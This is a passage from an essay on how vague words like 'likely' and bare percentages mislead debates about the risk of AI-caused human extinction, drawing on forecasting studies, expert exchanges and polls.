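But the median is stable here only because the two experts who used words are a minority, and both of their probabilities are above the other three. If three experts said "likely" and the others said 5% and 10%, the median would be the lowest of the three unstated probabilities, which could be anything above 50%. And if "likely" could apply to a probability of 15%, even the original median might fall to 15%.

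The median is stable because it does not depend on how far above 20% the highest answers are. It would be the same whether the two experts meant 51% or 99%, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone calculating expected deaths. It would be better to ask the two experts another question, such as whether catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 75 of the 100 balls are red.

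Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports eight studies with 7,334 participants, in which people usually averaged numerical forecasts but were more likely to "count" verbal ones, treating each as a further reason to be confident. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes an example in which two advisers predict whether some stocks will rise. When both gave a probability of 60% to 69%, most people kept to that range, but when both said "rather likely", many concluded that a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people's judgments towards "quite unlikely".

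Counting agreeing forecasts as added evidence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an outcome is initially as likely as not, and two advisers with independent evidence each arrive at 70%. Each adviser's evidence favours the outcome by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. If both advisers relied on the same evidence, the probability should stay at 70%. This reasoning applies equally to words and numbers. Strueder and Windschitl note that people combining forecasts are often insensitive to how independent the advisers are, though most of the research has used numerical forecasts.

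Experts on AI catastrophe have often read the same arguments, so a second expert who calls catastrophe "likely" may add little evidence. A listener who treats the second opinion as new evidence anyway could leave a debate thinking that catastrophe is very likely, whereas a listener who hears two experts say "10%" would probably settle on 10%. Each extra speaker may therefore help the side that uses words more than the side that uses numbers.

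### Questions that reveal a real difference

Nina, Karl and Omar could find out where they disagree by asking one another five questions:

1. **What has to happen, by when, and under what conditions?** This should come first, because otherwise their later answers may be about different things.
2. **Is it more likely than not?** If Nina says yes and Omar says no, they disagree about the probability. If Nina also says no, by "likely" she may have meant ahead of the alternatives, or more likely than other disasters.
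3. **Is it more likely than drawing ball 7 from an urn of ten numbered balls?** Omar should say that the two are equally likely. Karl's answer will show whether he thinks catastrophe more or less likely than Omar does, which "unlikely" left open.
4. **What evidence do you have that the others don't?** If their answers still differ after they share it, they are interpreting the same evidence differently.
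5. **What would you do if you accepted someone else's probability?** If Karl would oppose a treaty to restrict AI even at Omar's 10%, they disagree about the treaty's costs or benefits as well as, or instead of, the risk.

The second and third questions ask only for comparisons, so the answers make sense on both views of "likely".

### The exchange over Hubinger's 10%

The argument that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026 mixed words and numbers. Hubinger backed Coxon's warning and put the probability of extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade", while Marcus denied that AI would kill all humans by 2030.

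Marcus and Hubinger may disagree less than they seem to, because the periods they are talking about differ by about six years. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% over the decade, spread evenly across the years, would put the risk before the end of 2030 at about 4%, and so give Marcus's prediction a 96% chance of being true. Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems, which would make the risk by then even lower.

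They probably do disagree, judging by Marcus's reasons. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon, and has never seen a convincing account of how superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Both doubts also apply to the early 2030s. We would have to ask Marcus about 2036 to learn how far apart the two sides are.

The conflict with Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, is clearer. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) describes the probability of complete extinction as "so low it isn't worth discussing". Lambert doesn't give a period, but extinction within a decade can't be more probable than extinction at any time, so if the second is negligible, the first is too. Lambert is also talking about the same event as Hubinger, and praises Hubinger for being clear about it.

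It is hard to see how a 10% probability of everyone's death could be "so low it isn't worth discussing". Lambert and Hubinger therefore disagree about extinction on either view of likelihood, although only Hubinger gave a number. They may agree about lesser disasters, since Lambert thinks the probability of AI-caused cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, for example, is worth debating.

Hubinger's ">10%" is also less definite than 10%. Taken literally, it is true if the probability is 60%, so someone who thought extinction more likely than not could agree with it. Listeners infer that Hubinger's own figure is not far above 10%, because otherwise he would probably have chosen a higher minimum. If Nina had been arguing with Hubinger instead of Omar, her claim would have conflicted only with this inference, not with the literal meaning of ">10%".

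Reports of the statement changed it in ways that matter for such comparisons:

| Version | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | the next decade | none | above 10% |
| Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, opening sentence | "in the future" | without proper safeguards | 10% |
| Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math* | by 2030 | none | above 10% |

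Maxwell and Shendruk both quote the original post, so readers can check it. But at a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade, more than twice Hubinger's minimum. Maxwell's condition instead lowers the overall risk. If there is a 50% chance that proper safeguards will be in place, and they would prevent extinction, then a 10% risk without them means a 5% risk overall.

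Lists of experts' estimates can also create a conflict by replacing words with numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%", though LeCun himself said that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A probability of 0% contradicts an estimate of one in a thousand, but LeCun's comparison is consistent with that estimate if a nuclear holocaust is much more likely than one in a thousand.

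### Surveys in words and surveys in numbers

The same problem arises in polls. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% of whom said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The other 73% did not necessarily disagree with Hubinger. Someone who put extinction at 12% would presumably not call it likely, and the poll would group them with people who think it impossible. The title also changes "likely" to "could". Many people who think extinction could happen don't think it likely, so a poll that asked about "could" would probably have found more than 27%.

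More than nine in ten of the voters who called extinction likely did not rank AI among their top two issues. This group made up a quarter of all voters. Some of them may expect extinction only in the distant future. The magazine's Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Either way, these voters give AI a lower priority than Gowers thought a 30% risk would require, so we can't infer what people want done from whether they call extinction likely.

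*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard for the numerical probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI development continued "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the range from 40% to 60%. That range includes both people who think the outcome more likely than not and people who think it less likely than not, whom a verbal question could have separated.

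A 2023 survey had asked AI researchers nearly the same question without the word "unimpeded", and their median answer was 5%. We can't treat the difference as a simple disagreement between the audience and the AI researchers. The Harvard researchers point out that their audience chose to attend, that the added condition may have mattered, and that AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey.

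Changing from words to numbers can also make the same public seem to have changed its mind. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated from a survey that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In a later survey, it asked for the percentage likelihood of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common was about 1%.

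If the people who chose "not at all likely" are also those who would give the lowest percentages, they correspond to the bottom 66% of the numerical answers. The answers between the median and the 66th percentile were all at least 15%, so about a quarter of the people who thought extinction "not at all likely" would have put it at 15% or more.

Perhaps some people call a 15% risk "not at all likely", or perhaps asking for a percentage leads them to give higher figures than they would otherwise have had in mind. The two surveys had different participants, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. But a journalist could use them to report either that two-thirds of Americans dismiss the risk or that Americans put it at 26% on average, and readers who saw both claims might think that the public was deeply divided or had changed its mind.

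### When people share a number

Asking everyone for a percentage won't reveal every disagreement, because people may still mean different things by "doom" or not say what period their estimate covers. Axios, for example, lists Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction alongside Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Even if both had said 20%, they might have disagreed about how likely extinction is. Estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

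Even people who agree on the event and the period can reach the same number for opposite reasons. Suppose Ruth and Sam both put the probability of extinction within a decade at 10%, and both think that only superintelligence could cause it.

| | Superintelligence within a decade | Extinction, if someone builds it | Extinction within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |
| Sam | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

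If a company announced tomorrow that it had built superintelligence, Ruth would say that extinction was likely and Sam would say that it was unlikely. Those answers would have shown a disagreement that couldn't be seen from the 10% they both gave.

An expert can also give a low number either because they reject the arguments for catastrophe or because they have never encountered them. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Two experts who both say 1% may therefore have different reasons, and one may be much more likely than the other to change their mind after reading the arguments.

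The objection is correct, but it is not a reason to prefer words. If Ruth and Sam had both said "unlikely", they could have differed in all the same ways and also about the overall probability. Giving the same number rules out that last difference and makes the others easier to find, because they can then compare their figures for each step.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to numerical estimates of AI existential risk because the public takes them for expert estimates based on evidence. He would rather researchers explained how things could go wrong and warned people without inventing a probability, though he accepts that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs.

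A dispute between a verbal claim and a numerical one requires that comparison. If Hubinger had written only that AI could kill all humans, Lambert could have agreed, because "could" is compatible with even a probability too low to be worth discussing.
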